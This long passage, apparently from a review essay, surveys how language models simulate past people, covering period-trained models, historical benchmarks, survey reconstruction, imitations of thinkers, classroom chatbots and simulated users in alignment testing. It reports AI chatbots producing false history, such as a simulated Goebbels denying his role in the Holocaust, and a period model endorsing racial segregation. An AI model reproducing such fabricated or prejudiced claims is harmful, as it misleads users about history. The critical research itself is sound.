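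Adding labourers' letters would change little by itself. Two hundred letters of 300 words each come to 60,000 words, fewer than in many novels. Developers could repeat the letters many times during training, but the model might then memorise the phrases of 200 people without learning how other labourers differed from them.

Small collections have much more influence during tuning. Breen, who tested talkie before its release, thinks the etiquette books made it talk more like someone in a late Victorian parlour, although the base model can write perfectly well about the 1920s. He suggests tuning the same base model on Old Bailey transcripts to give it a different voice, though it would then sound like people answering questions in court.

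Breen also asked talkie for its age, profession and home in 70 separate runs. The personas it described were overwhelmingly male, often lived in London, and included physicians, journalists and gentlemen, roughly as one would expect of people who published books.

Polay and colleagues argue that the chatbot talkie presents the views of a narrow elite as those of 1930. When they asked whether it would let a Black professor teach its child, it answered that it would not and that Black professors should teach only Black pupils. Many people did think so, but W. E. B. Du Bois, a Black professor, had been publishing books against such views for decades. The reply therefore does not represent everything in print at the time, let alone everyone alive. A researcher would need many replies to see whether talkie ever gives the opposing view.

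Outsiders cannot easily find out how much of Du Bois's writing talkie was trained on, because its developers have not released the training text. Polay and colleagues ask them to release it. Farr recalls that when she met two of the developers five months before talkie's release, they showed little interest in her questions about what the collection would leave out. This is only one side's account, but a lack of interest would fit a project designed mainly to study language models. Someone who uses talkie to study people needs to know what was left out more than its developers did.

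### A cutoff is not a standpoint

Talkie is presented as a model "from 1930", but its answers often place it decades earlier. When Breen asked it 100 times what year it was, the median answer was about 1860. When asked who was president of the United States, it sometimes answered Herbert Hoover, who held office in 1930, but it once answered James Buchanan and added that people expected Abraham Lincoln to succeed him.

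This is how a text predictor should behave if its training text covers many decades and nothing in the question indicates who is speaking. Small cues can change which period its answers resemble. When Breen asked for a poem and wrote "Discoveries" with a capital letter, talkie produced Victorian verse, while more modern wording brought the verse closer to the 1920s. The etiquette books may also have made its answers more typical of the nineteenth century. Asking the base model the same question under newspaper headlines from different years would help separate the effect of tuning from that of the older text.

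An undated answer is hard to use as evidence of what people thought. In 1820, English law still allowed hanging for many kinds of theft, but by 1930 the courts used it almost only for murder. If a researcher asks talkie 100 times whether the state should execute criminals, some answers may reflect the debate of 1820 and others the debate of 1930. Their average would not describe opinion in any single year. Skinner objected for the same reason to descriptions of Locke's thought that combined his early and late opinions.

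A researcher can state a year in the prompt, but this works only as far as the model has learned which opinions belong to which year. Reprints make this harder to learn, since a book from 1925 may contain an essay from 1840. Breen suggests training models on text from a single decade, which would narrow the range of years but leave far less training text. Even if all of TypewriterLM's training text came from the nineteenth century, an average decade would supply about 5 billion tokens, a fiftieth of what talkie was trained on.

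Text printed in a single decade would also be a poor match for the people who lived in it. A woman of seventy in 1930 had learned to read in the 1860s, and some of her opinions probably dated from then. She would have remembered the 1860s while knowing that they were past.

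## Tests against texts and surveys from the past

People who have died can't judge whether a simulation of them is convincing, but passages by people like them survive. A researcher can hide a real passage from the period, ask a model to write one in its place, and compare the two.

In 2025, Underwood and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could imitate the prose of books first published between 1905 and 1914. They gave it a paragraph from each book, along with the publication date, and asked it to continue in the same style. They judged the results with a separate model trained to estimate a passage's date from its style. That model most often dated the real continuations to the early twentieth century and GPT-4o's to the twenty-first. Giving GPT-4o 20 examples of period prose instead of one did not help. Given a passage about the use of "cold light" in photography from a 1913 book on cinema,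 GPT-4o continued with advice about wildlife and candid shots.

Two other methods did much better with this judge: training a small model, GPT-1914, only on books from 1880 to 1914, and fine-tuning a modern model, GPT-4o-mini, on about 2,000 period passages. The researchers measured how far the estimated dates of each model's text diverged from those of the real passages, with 0 meaning identical distributions. GPT-4o scored at least 0.31, GPT-1914 0.006, and the fine-tuned model 0.002.

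The judge probably relied on coarse clues, so the researchers also asked human experts. They picked 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently. In 1914, for example, Alsace was part of Germany, and many doctors thought that beriberi, a vitamin deficiency, came from a fungus. Three experts read models' answers on these subjects and decided whether each could have been written that year. They accepted 48% of GPT-4o-mini's answers, 64% of GPT-4o's and 80% of those from fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o-mini. But the experts found the task very hard, particularly when judging how prejudiced an answer should be. Nobody knew what share of real passages they would have accepted.

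A second group of experts therefore saw four answers to each question and tried to pick the real one. They chose the real passage 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30%, GPT-4o's 10% and GPT-4o-mini's 4%. Fine-tuning had clearly helped, but when the experts chose either the real passage or the fine-tuned model's answer, they picked the real one about 65% of the time. If the two had been equally convincing, that figure would have been 50%.

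The human tests did not include GPT-1914, so the tentative conclusion that a model may have to be trained on period prose from the start is based on the shortcomings of the other methods. GPT-1914 was also too small to write very coherently.

### A speaker and a date for every question

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a much larger test, with 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. The texts include diaries, letters, newspapers, trial records, textbooks and novels. The researchers began with a random selection of library books and dropped those by well-known authors, whose work models are more likely to have memorised. They added more books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man, and books published in cities such as Bombay, Dublin and Tokyo.

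About two fifths of the questions ask for a missing sentence or phrase, just under a third ask for a new passage or line of dialogue, and the rest test knowledge and reasoning. A person of the time could not have answered some of the knowledge questions. One asks, from the standpoint of a 1924 radio handbook, about the advantage of an antenna that did not exist until the 1940s, and the correct reply is "insufficient information".

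Every question comes with a description of the source, usually including a date and a nationality or occupation. One asks how central Thomas Babington Macaulay was to the rise of Western education in India. Macaulay was a British official who wrote a famous memorandum in 1835 in favour of teaching in English. The model has to answer as Baman Das Basu, an Indian physician and nationalist, would have in his 1922 history of education under the East India Company. Basu wrote that Indians themselves had led the change, and that the Hindu College existed long before Macaulay's memorandum.

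One of the wrong answers comes from an 1882 report by a colonial government commission, which credited Macaulay with tipping the decision in favour of English. The answer is authentic period prose and is wrong only because Basu would not have said it. A model that can imitate the period but not the speaker therefore has no good way to distinguish it from the right answer.

A model might also answer correctly because Basu's book was in its training data. To check for this, the researchers took 16 of the study's books, removed 60 invented or obscure names from passages, and asked four models to fill them in. All 240 answers were wrong. This is good evidence that those models had not memorised the books word for word, though a model could still reproduce a book's argument without being able to supply its names. The check also did not include GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI models that later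 scored highest.

### Two ways to score an answer

When a model's weights are public, researchers can give it the authentic answer and several wrong ones and calculate how probable the model makes each. *Chronologic* summarises the result with a Brier score:

Brier score = average of (probability assigned to an answer − truth)²

Truth is 1 for the authentic answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a lower score is better. Suppose the question about Macaulay has five possible answers. A model that gives Basu's answer a probability of 0.6 and each of the others 0.1 scores 0.04. A model that gives the commission's answer 0.6 and each of the others, including Basu's, 0.1 scores 0.24. A model that gives all five the same probability scores 0.16.

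The other method is to let the model write its own answer. For 520 of the simpler questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each answer with the authentic one, without knowing which was which, and passed it if it was at least as good. The remaining 346 questions, including the one about Macaulay, allow for many partly convincing answers. For these, Claude Sonnet 5 repeatedly chose the better of two answers, and a Bradley–Terry model turned the results into a strength for each answer, much as chess ratings turn wins and losses into a rating for each player:

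chance that A beats B = e^a ÷ (e^a + e^b)

Here a and b are the strengths of the two answers. Suppose Basu's answer has a strength of 2, the commission's −1, and a model's attempt 0.5. The attempt would beat the commission's answer about 82% of the time and Basu's about 18% of the time.

The researchers converted these strengths to a scale from 0 to 100. Some questions have two or more authentic answers, so the researchers could score one of them as if a model had written it. For convenience, they set the scale so that such answers average 90; otherwise the average would have been between 33 and 65. A score of 70 therefore means that a model's answers fall somewhat short of authentic ones, not that 70% of them are convincing.

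Six people also compared 90 pairs of answers, many of them chosen to be close. They agreed with the automated ranking 69% of the time and with one another 67% of the time. The ranking is therefore about as reliable as one person's judgement, which is not very reliable on this task. Because both automated judges were Claude models, the researchers did not test any models from Anthropic.

### Probable answers and plausible answers

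The two methods produced very different rankings. The middle columns of the table give the share of questions for which the authentic answer was the most probable, and the last two give scores for free writing.

| Model | Missing text, by probability | New passages, by probability | Missing text, free writing | New passages, free writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base | 39.5% | 24.9% | 1.5 | 12.6 |
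| Talkie, tuned | 37.4% | 23.8% | 6.3 | 32.9 |
| Talkie's modern twin, base | 18.2% | 13.6% | – | – |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6% | 9.5% | 7.3 | 13.2 |
| GPT-4o | – | – | 35.0 | 26.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | – | – | 65.6 | 44.0 |
| GPT-5.6 | – | – | 91.0 | 71.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 93.0 | 71.4 |

The base version of Talkie did best on the probability measure in every category. It beat its modern counterpart by a wide margin, which suggests that its training text caused the difference. However, Yakura and colleagues caution that no available model differs from a period model only in its training cutoff.

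Modern models sometimes did worse than chance because they assigned low probability to old-fashioned wording, even when the content was right. Fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 7B, a small modern model, on 119 old books raised its result on missing text from 8.6% to 36.2%, close to Talkie's. Much of Talkie's lead on missing text may therefore come from familiarity with old prose, which is easy to acquire. Talkie's lead on new passages, where the speaker matters more, was harder to match, because fine-tuning raised Qwen's result there only from 9.5% to 14.9%.

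Even Talkie's probabilities were not very informative. Its Brier score was 0.157 and the worst model's was 0.163, while spreading probability evenly over five answers would score 0.16. The comparison is rough because the number of answers varies between questions, but it suggests that Talkie often ranked the authentic answer first by a small margin.

The large commercial models scored far higher in free writing. They mostly scored above 85 for filling in missing text and for knowledge, but none scored above 71.7 for writing new passages. Talkie did badly partly because it could not follow the instructions, and even its tuned version struggled to fill a gap in a paragraph. The tuned version still beat GPT-4o, a generally much more capable model, at writing new passages. The commercial models are also far larger than Talkie, so these results do not show that modern training text is better for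 simulating the past.

Which score matters depends on the purpose. A student talking to a simulated Basu may need only one plausible answer at a time. A historian who wants to know how acceptable a piece of advice about manners was in 1910 needs probabilities that reflect how people wrote then, as does a researcher simulating the spread of opinion in a population.

### Wrong speakers and false thees

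Underwood and colleagues tested whether models use the description of the speaker by giving GPT-5.4 questions paired with descriptions taken from other questions. Its score for new passages fell from 68.0 to 54.3, and its scores for missing text and knowledge fell by 6 to 7 points. The model therefore adjusts to the stated speaker and date. But even with the wrong descriptions it scored higher than GPT-4.1 did with the right ones, which means that much of the score comes from the question itself and from general skill. The experiment changed the speaker and the date together, so it can't separate their effects.

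The best models are very good at writing passages that match a given date. On average, GPT-6 Astra's passages seemed to date from about four years after the target, compared with 79 years for GPT-4o and about 13 for the tuned version of Talkie.

A passage can fit its period and still be unconvincing. The commercial models tended to exaggerate whatever makes the past seem different from the present. Characters in simulated nineteenth-century novels said "thee" and "thou" where characters in real novels would not have, and women became excessively pious. Models simulating living groups make a similar mistake when they have a person with impaired vision relate every opinion to sight. A search for anachronisms would not catch this problem, because a simulated Victorian woman who mentions God in every sentence may use only words and beliefs of her time.

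Anachronism can also be subtle. An 1888 medical textbook called the stroke of the heart's ventricle "the real cause" of blood flow, while a modern model called the heart's contraction and relaxation "the primary driver". The model's words all existed in 1888, but "primary driver" was rare before 1960, and it allows for other causes, which "the real cause" does not. *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that when a model wrote entries for the 1911 edition of *Roget's Thesaurus*, it used present-day words and none of the obsolete ones.

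Some anachronisms come from knowing what happened later. GPT-4o was asked to answer as a US Army engineer in 1861 whether guns with rifled barrels, which were more accurate, would replace smooth-bore ones on the coast. It answered that both would remain in use "until rifled technology matures further", and scored only 16 out of 100. Underwood and colleagues suspect that the judge penalised this confidence about the future. The real engineer also expected rifled guns to become important, but he did not write as though the matter were settled.

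Style and knowledge may be hard to separate inside a model as well. *Time Travel Engine* (2026) describes a method of shifting a model's internal state towards an earlier era, which made the model use less knowledge from after that era. When the researchers removed the main stylistic part of the shift, the model used more of this later knowledge again. If this holds generally, asking a simulated Victorian to speak plain modern English could also make her think more like a modern person.

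Underwood and colleagues think the remedy may be more self-criticism. They took poor answers from several reasoning models and asked each model to choose between its own answer and the authentic one. The models chose the authentic answer 71% to 84% of the time. The researchers therefore suggest that the first convincing historical chatbots may be modern models that reflect on the difference between past and present, as Gadamer thought every interpreter must, rather than models that lack information about later events.

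That is plausible for conversation, but recognising a bad answer is easier than writing a good one, and the experiment did not test whether models could use their criticisms to improve. Scores for new passages rose quickly from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6, but GPT-6 Astra did no better than GPT-5.6. A model that knows what happened later would also have to suppress that knowledge in every answer. This may be feasible for a paragraph, but it is an unreliable way to study what people expected to happen.

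### Filling gaps in old surveys

Researchers can compare simulated opinions from recent decades with surveys taken at the time. The General Social Survey has run since 1972, but it has asked most of its questions in only one or two years. In *AI-Augmented Surveys*, Kim and Lee (2023) tried to reconstruct the missing answers, such as what Americans thought of same-sex marriage in the 1970s.

The researchers used a small language model to turn the wording of each question into a list of numbers, rather than asking a model to play a role. They then trained a network on the survey to learn a similar list for each of 68,846 participants and for each year, and to predict whether a participant would agree with a statement. To test it, they repeatedly removed all the answers to some questions in some years and predicted them from the rest.

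The network's predicted share of people who agreed was within 3 percentage points of the real share in about half of the cases, and within 5 points in about three quarters. Its average error was 4.6 points for years before the earliest remaining answers to a question. A simple trend line drawn through a question's other years was slightly more accurate overall, with an average error of 3.0 points compared with the network's 3.8. The network is most useful when a question has answers from only one other year, because a trend line needs at least two. Its error in those cases was 5.1 points. Another useful baseline would be to assume that opinion had not changed since that year.

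The network relied most on the wording of the questions, and next on the participants' other answers. When Kim and Lee scrambled its information about the questions, its chance of ranking someone who agreed above someone who disagreed fell from 86% to 51%, which is little better than guessing. Scrambling its information about participants lowered that chance to 72%, but scrambling the years lowered it by less than one percentage point, probably because participants' other answers already reflected the opinions of the time. The method fills gaps in existing surveys, so it can't estimate opinions from a year in which nobody was surveyed.

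Kim and Lee also compared their reconstructions with polls by other organisations. The estimated rise in support for same-sex marriage closely followed polls taken from 1992 onwards, but the estimates for the 1970s and 1980s remain unchecked. Where the General Social Survey had not included a question, the reconstruction differed from the other polls by 12.0 points on average. When both the survey and the other polls had included a question, their results differed by 11.2 points. The reconstruction was therefore nearly as close to the other polls as the real survey was, but differences this large mean the comparison can't confirm an estimate to within a few points.

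The network was much less accurate on questions that were not in its training data for any year, with only 17.5% of estimates within 5 points. It was also less accurate for racial minorities and people with less education or lower incomes, and it understated the variety of opinion within most groups.

### Asking for a different year

Most people who want a simulation of the past will name a year in the prompt. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with 10,360 pairs of survey results from 72 countries between 1985 and 2022. Each pair covers the same question in the same country in two different years. Six models predicted the share of people who gave each answer in each year. To separate errors about a country in general from errors about how it changed, the researchers kept only the three quarters of questions on which each model's undated predictions came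 closest to any real survey.

When opinion had changed noticeably, a model's predictions for the two years were both closer to the results from just one of those years in 80% to 87% of pairs. Each prediction was closest to the results for its own year in only 9% to 15% of pairs. In Canada, for example, attitudes to abortion shifted markedly between 1999 and 2022, but Llama 3.3 70B predicted similar answers for both years. Naming the year improved predictions about as often as it worsened them, although naming the earlier year helped, on average, when opinion had changed most.

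*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) found the same weakness by placing 40 countries on a map of cultural values. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with survival to self-expression. When the prompt named no year, four recent models put countries near their latest surveyed positions, though the survey that best matched a model's placement was on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one. For ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the typical model captured only 45% to 68% of the change.

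The models usually got the direction of change right, but nearly every country had moved towards secular values and self-expression, so predicting that every society modernises would usually give the right direction too. Six countries had clearly reversed course, and the four models reproduced the reversal in only four of 24 cases. For Zimbabwe, the values simulated by Claude Opus 4.8 changed direction at the right time but moved only 19% of the real distance.

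Models were probably trained on many reports of these surveys, and this leakage should have made both tests easier, so the failures are more informative than successes would have been. A researcher who asks a modern model for English opinion in 1900 and then in 1910 should not treat the difference between the answers as evidence that opinion changed.

Researchers could test period models in a similar way. The archive that Kim and Lee used contains American polls from as early as 1935, and one of the Ranke-4B models has a cutoff of 1933. Researchers could ask that model questions that pollsters asked a few years later, with little risk that the results were in its training data. The test would be imperfect, because early pollsters interviewed too few women, Black people and poor people.

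### People who left no writing

Wilkens (2026), in *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*, points out that nobody alive can describe social life before about 1930 from experience, so even expert judges cannot replace comparison with surviving records. Underwood and colleagues acknowledge that the texts behind *Chronologic* favour the elite, and that it would be very hard to build a test for a simulation of people picked at random from the streets of 1850.

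Censuses include people who wrote nothing. *What Do Language Models Know About the Past?* (2026) compared six models' accounts of American occupations with census figures from 1850 to 2024. The models did well for 1850 to 1880 and from 1950 onwards, but poorly for 1900 to 1940. The paper suggests that copyright has kept sources from the early twentieth century out of training text. That explanation fits the 1930s better than the 1900s, because American books from before 1931 are now out of copyright. A model that passes this test could help a researcher include the right number of farm labourers in a simulated population, but the test does not show whether the model can simulate their opinions, which the census did not record.

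When a population left no written records, researchers can check little beyond the simulation itself. In *Deterministic Narrative Gravity*, which they present as a proof of concept, Colmenero-Fernández and Ortega Alvarado (2026) simulated a young warrior collecting a sword from a blacksmith in an Iron Age hillfort in north-western Iberia. They showed that their program could reproduce the conversation exactly on the same kind of computer, and that larger models kept the negotiation going without obvious anachronisms. Exact repetition lets other researchers inspect the simulation, but it doesn't show that the conversation is true to the period.

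Some English farm labourers in 1900 joined unions, some emigrated, and many could vote. Records of these actions could contradict a simulation in which every labourer is content with his wages and loyal to his landlord. But a vote for the Liberals would not reveal why a labourer cast it, and none of these records would show what he thought about capital punishment.

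## Imitations of named thinkers and historical figures, and what users take from them

Researchers can check a simulation of a famous philosopher against much more evidence than one of a farm labourer, including the philosopher's books and letters and the judgement of readers who know how he argued. The best-known test simulated the American philosopher Daniel Dennett while he was still alive. Anna Strasser, one of the researchers, explained in Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher* that they could ask Dennett what he thought of the simulated answers, which they could not have done with Kant.

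### A model of Daniel Dennett

In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on 15 of Dennett's books and 269 of his articles. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions, then asked the model the same ones and kept four of the model's answers to each, without picking the best. Then 425 people tried to tell Dennett's answers from the model's.

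The 25 experts on Dennett's work identified his answer 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing and the 80% the researchers had predicted. If the experts guessed at random whenever they didn't recognise his answer, they recognised it about 39% of the time. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, while the 98 ordinary participants did little better than chance.

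On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's. One of these questions was whether people could ever build a robot that has beliefs. Eleven of the 25 experts chose the model's answer that some robots already had beliefs. Five chose Dennett's answer, which was that smart machines have no beliefs because they cannot act on them.

Eric Schwitzgebel defends the experts in *DigiDan's "Mistake"* (2025). For most of his career, Dennett argued that anything has beliefs if people can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it does, and he included chess computers. He became more sceptical about AI late in life, but only a small part of his writing reflects this. The model's answer therefore matched most of his books but not his view when the researchers asked him. Developers could give recent writing more weight, but Schwitzgebel warns that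 relying too heavily on a small amount of text can make the results unstable.

When experts mistake a model's answer for Dennett's, this shows only that the answer fits what they expect of him. The model may not share his views, and in this case it expressed a view he had given up. Schwitzgebel and his colleagues did not think the model held philosophical opinions at all.

GPT-3 is now very old, but newer models can also play a thinker without adopting his beliefs. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures, including Darwin, and five typical people of past eras. They used a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's internal activity whether the model treats a statement as true. On their scale, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

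Fine-tuning on 300 example answers made the model identify itself as the character 98% of the time, but its internal score for false beliefs of the period, such as that light travels through an invisible "ether", rose by only 0.05. When the researchers had the character assert such a belief and then replied that many experts disagreed, the model kept asserting it 14% of the time. A real Victorian physicist would probably not have given up the ether over a mention of unnamed experts. More intensive character training raised the 14% to 62%, although the internal score still rose by only 0.12.

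Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may partly measure how likely a statement is to appear in text. Claude models also wrote the list of period beliefs and the 300 example answers, so the study tests how deeply a model takes on a role, not how closely the role matches the real Darwin.

### Judges who know the person

The most similar recent tests concern private individuals. In November 2026, Wellyanto and colleagues had 20 friends and colleagues of one researcher on the team each chat for up to ten minutes with both that researcher and a simulation of them. Thirteen of the 20 correctly identified the researcher. In ten more chats, judges chose between the simulation and a friend imitating the researcher, and they picked the simulation seven times.

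Neither result differs reliably from chance, but the samples are too small to show that the simulation was as convincing as the person. With 13 correct choices out of 20, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. The rules also barred personal questions unrelated to the topic, which a suspicious friend would ask first.

How convincing an imitation seems depends heavily on how well the judges know the person. *Individual Turing Test* (2026) simulated one volunteer's replies using their private messages. Five strangers chose the simulated replies at least about as often as the real ones, while seven acquaintances clearly preferred the real ones. Ordinary readers and experts in the Dennett study differed in the same way. If a museum visitor finds a simulated Darwin convincing, that is therefore weak evidence that a Darwin scholar would.

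A simulation can also seem faithful by copying its subject's words. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) had six models imitate 100 Amazon reviewers, then measured how close each imitation was to the reviewer's own style. Gemini 3 Pro appeared to do best, but it had reused whole sentences and phrases from the sample reviews. Similarly, a simulated Dennett that only recited Dennett would sound exactly like him but could not answer a new question. Bhavya Sharma, a student who built a replica of Eric Schwitzgebel, describes this as a trade-off between fidelity and novelty.

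When the person is alive, he can judge the new answers himself. The philosopher Matti Häyry interviewed a chatbot version of Peter Singer, an Australian philosopher known for his work on animals, and then asked Singer about its answers. *Do philosophers stand in the way of their own philosophy?* (Häyry, 2025) reports that the answers were close to what Häyry would expect from Singer, except that the chatbot tended to avoid confrontation at crucial points, and Singer agreed. This was a single interview, but avoiding confrontation is a serious fault in a simulation of a philosopher famous for unpopular conclusions.

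### Predicting what the dead wrote

Researchers cannot ask Darwin whether a simulation has made his views milder, but they can withhold some of his writings and test whether the simulation predicts them. For example, they might give a model everything he wrote up to 1870, describe the occasion of a letter from 1875, and compare the model's reply with the real one.

A good prediction might still reflect only general knowledge of how Victorian naturalists wrote letters. The researchers therefore need a baseline that knows the period and the kind of document but nothing about Darwin:

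personal gain = score with the person's writings − score with only the period and genre

If a simulation picked the real letter out of several candidates 60% of the time and the baseline picked it 52% of the time, knowledge of Darwin would account for only 8 percentage points of the simulation's accuracy.

*Beyond Recall* (Gulaya, 2026) tested how well a language model could predict the responses of 14 autobiographers, from Saint Augustine to Mary Seacole, a nineteenth-century Jamaican-British nurse. Gulaya's software used the first half of each book to describe how the author tended to reason. Claude Haiku 4.5 then predicted how the author responded to situations in the second half. Five language models scored each prediction from 1, for a refusal or an irrelevant answer, to 5, for predicting the specific outcome.

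For the nine authors the model had the least knowledge of, adding the description and a list of facts raised the average score by 0.89 points. Much of this gain may come from the model guessing more often. It hedged or declined in 41% of its answers when it had no information about the author, compared with 0.4% when it had the facts and the description. A refusal scores 1 and a wrong prediction about the right person scores 2, so guessing raises the score even when the guess is wrong.

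A more informative comparison gave the model a description of the wrong author. Across all 14, the correct description alone raised scores by 0.35 points and a description of another author, chosen at random, raised them by 0.15, so only about 0.20 points depended on having the right person. Gulaya did not test descriptions of other writers from the same period and genre. That comparison would probably reduce the 0.20 further, since a description of another Victorian nurse should help more with Seacole than a description of Augustine does. Gulaya also built the tool being tested, so an independent test would be valuable.

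The model may also have learned from the "hidden" halves during training, since all 14 books are in free online libraries. One partial check for such leakage is to give a model the opening of a hidden document and see whether it can continue the text word for word. Grigorian and Yaghoobian did this with TimeCapsule, using the first 50 tokens. But a model that fails to continue the text may still have learned what Darwin thought from biographies that quote his letters.

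In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate small model from scratch on each of eight authors, so they could control what text each model was trained on. Each model predicted text withheld from training better when it was by its own author than when it was by the others. The method also supported the view that Ruth Plumly Thompson, not L. Frank Baum, wrote the fifteenth *Oz* book. However, a model can learn an author's style well enough to predict the next word without being able to predict the author's opinions.

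Yakura and colleagues suggest taking a period model, training it further on one person's writings up to a certain date, and testing it on that person's later writings. Giving the original period model the same test would supply the missing baseline. A third version, trained further on writings by the person's contemporaries, would show whether any improvement came from that person's writings in particular. The test would have to use writings that were unpublished at the period model's cutoff, such as private letters.

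Even a perfect score on such a test would have limited meaning. People write for an audience, so a letter in which Darwin reassured a religious friend shows what he chose to tell her, which may differ from what he believed. A diary is usually better evidence, though some diarists also expect readers. If a user asks Darwin about editing human genes, the simulation can at best extend what he wrote about related subjects. Under Skinner's rule, the result can't be presented as something Darwin meant.

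### Chatbots in the classroom

Developers have released historical chatbots without waiting for such tests. In June 2024, UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, warned about their effect on knowledge of the Holocaust, and Euronews (2024) reported that one app already let users talk to Adolf Hitler. The International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance, an intergovernmental body, reports in *New UNESCO report warns that Generative AI threatens Holocaust memory* that the Historical Figures App produced false claims that Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, was not intentionally involved in the Holocaust and had tried to prevent violence against Jews. According to Courthouse News, the simulated Goebbels also claimed to have tried to save Jewish lives.

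In March 1942, the real Goebbels wrote approvingly in his diary about the murder of Jews. Anyone who had compared the chatbot's answers with this entry would have found the error.

UNESCO's *AI and the Holocaust* lists invented facts as its first concern, and the Alliance explains that models tend to invent history when they lack data. Missing data is a poor explanation for invented facts in imitations of Goebbels, because historians have written about him at length. Tuning is a more likely cause. Lyman and colleagues found that tuned models seldom expressed hostility even when told to play someone who disliked a group, and the Singer chatbot's reluctance to disagree also suggests an effect of tuning. Newer models may do better, but a developer would have to check each character against documents to know.

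The same tendency could make a simulated victim too forgiving, and users would be less likely to notice. An apologetic Goebbels contradicts well-known facts, but a survivor who speaks gently about her persecutors is believable because some survivors did speak that way. If hardly any of a victim's own words survive, as with the girl listed as Venus in the slave ship's records, users have no document to check the chatbot against.

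Tuned models may also reveal that they are only imitating a period. When Underwood and colleagues asked modern models to write as people in 1914, up to 20% of the answers included disclaimers such as not being familiar with something "as of 1914". Such disclaimers at least remind a pupil that she is talking to a machine, which marketing may encourage her to forget. Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026), in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, criticise companies that present simulations as faithful copies of people, including "grief-bots" of dead relatives and tools that predict which treatment a patient would want. Like Darwin, a patient who can no longer communicate cannot correct a simulation's mistakes.

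The educational argument for historical chatbots is that pupils can ask their own questions instead of only reading answers to other people's. Yakura and colleagues propose using period models in classrooms, museums and archives, where pupils could look for differences between the model's answers and the historical record. This would teach them about history and AI. It seems better than presenting the chatbot as an authority, because pupils would learn from its mistakes. To find out whether pupils learn more this way, researchers would have to compare them with a class that read the original letters, and test both some weeks later.

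### Talking to a model from 1930

*Time Machine Experiments*, published in September 2026, tested whether talking to a period model changes people's beliefs about the past. It focused on the "illusion of moral decline", the tendency to think that earlier generations were more moral. Yakura and colleagues recruited 240 people in the United States and Britain and randomly assigned 121 to talkie and 119 to GPT-5.5, a contemporary model.

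Participants first rated how much people today, 20 years ago and 100 years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good, on a scale from 1 to 7. They chatted with their model, then predicted how it would judge four practices, such as a married woman taking a paying job when her husband could support her. They had up to three attempts at each prediction and received feedback. After another chat, they repeated the ratings.

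| | Talkie | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of people 100 years ago, before | 5.49 | 5.54 |
| Rating of people 100 years ago, after | 4.66 | 5.39 |
| Reduction in perceived moral decline | 0.87 | 0.08 |
| Share who thought people valued morality less today, before | 61% | 54% |
| Share who thought people valued morality less today, after | 41% | 50% |

The average reduction was 0.79 points larger among participants who had talked to talkie (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.15), a medium-sized effect of 0.56 standard deviations. A randomly chosen participant from this group would show a larger reduction than a randomly chosen participant from the other group about 65% of the time. The effect on ratings of how well people lived up to their values was smaller, at 0.39 standard deviations.

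Participants who talked to talkie also agreed more strongly that the conversation had changed how they saw the past and present, but not that it had made them reconsider their own values. Those who predicted the model's judgements better did not change their beliefs more. Hearing unfamiliar opinions therefore seems to have mattered more than learning to reason like the model, which is a reason to be cautious about using such conversations to teach historical understanding.

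Yakura and colleagues list several limits. The models differed in size, style and ability as well as in the dates of their training text, so Talkie's modern twin would have been a closer comparison. Participants also knew which kind of model they were talking to. The researchers repeated the ratings within minutes, so the effect may not last longer than that.

The choice of topics probably increased the effect. The practices included interracial marriage, same-sex relations and hitting children, and the two models gave opposite answers on ten of the twelve. Participants also tended to ask talkie about women's rights and race. They may have lowered their ratings of how much people valued kindness and honesty because they disliked talkie's answers on these subjects.

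The experiment measured how far participants changed their minds, not whether their views became more accurate. The researchers compared talkie's judgements on eight of the practices with the earliest available polls, taken between 1936 and 1969, and found agreement on five. A model that made the people of 1930 seem harsher than they were might have reduced the "illusion" even more.

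## Simulated users, raters and citizens in alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend and to check whether they do. Researchers in this field simulate users who talk to a model, raters who judge its answers, and citizens who help choose its rules. Errors in these simulations can affect how developers train and release models that real people use.

### Users who are too easy to please

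A simulated user is a language model that plays the human side of a conversation. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) tests how assistants affect the people who use them, and its setup is typical. Its developers chose Claude Sonnet 5 to play the users after five experts rated the realism of several unnamed models. The prompt supplies a scenario and a persona, and asks for short messages that reveal information gradually. Software then varies how the messages are typed, and the conversation runs for up to six turns.

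Developers use conversations with simulated users to compare assistants and to train them, with the simulated users' reactions serving as feedback. For this purpose, a set of simulated users should vary in behavior as much as real users do, because an assistant that can handle only clear and patient people is not ready for release. Individual simulated users need not match particular people.

In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 real conversations with chatbots and had seven simulators attempt the same tasks. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in τ-bench, a test in which a simulated customer normally asks an AI agent to change a flight or return a purchase. The agent and the 165 tasks stayed the same.

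| | Real people | Simulated users | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words written per conversation | 150 | 418 (GPT-4o-mini), 659 (GPT-5.2) | Liu and colleagues |
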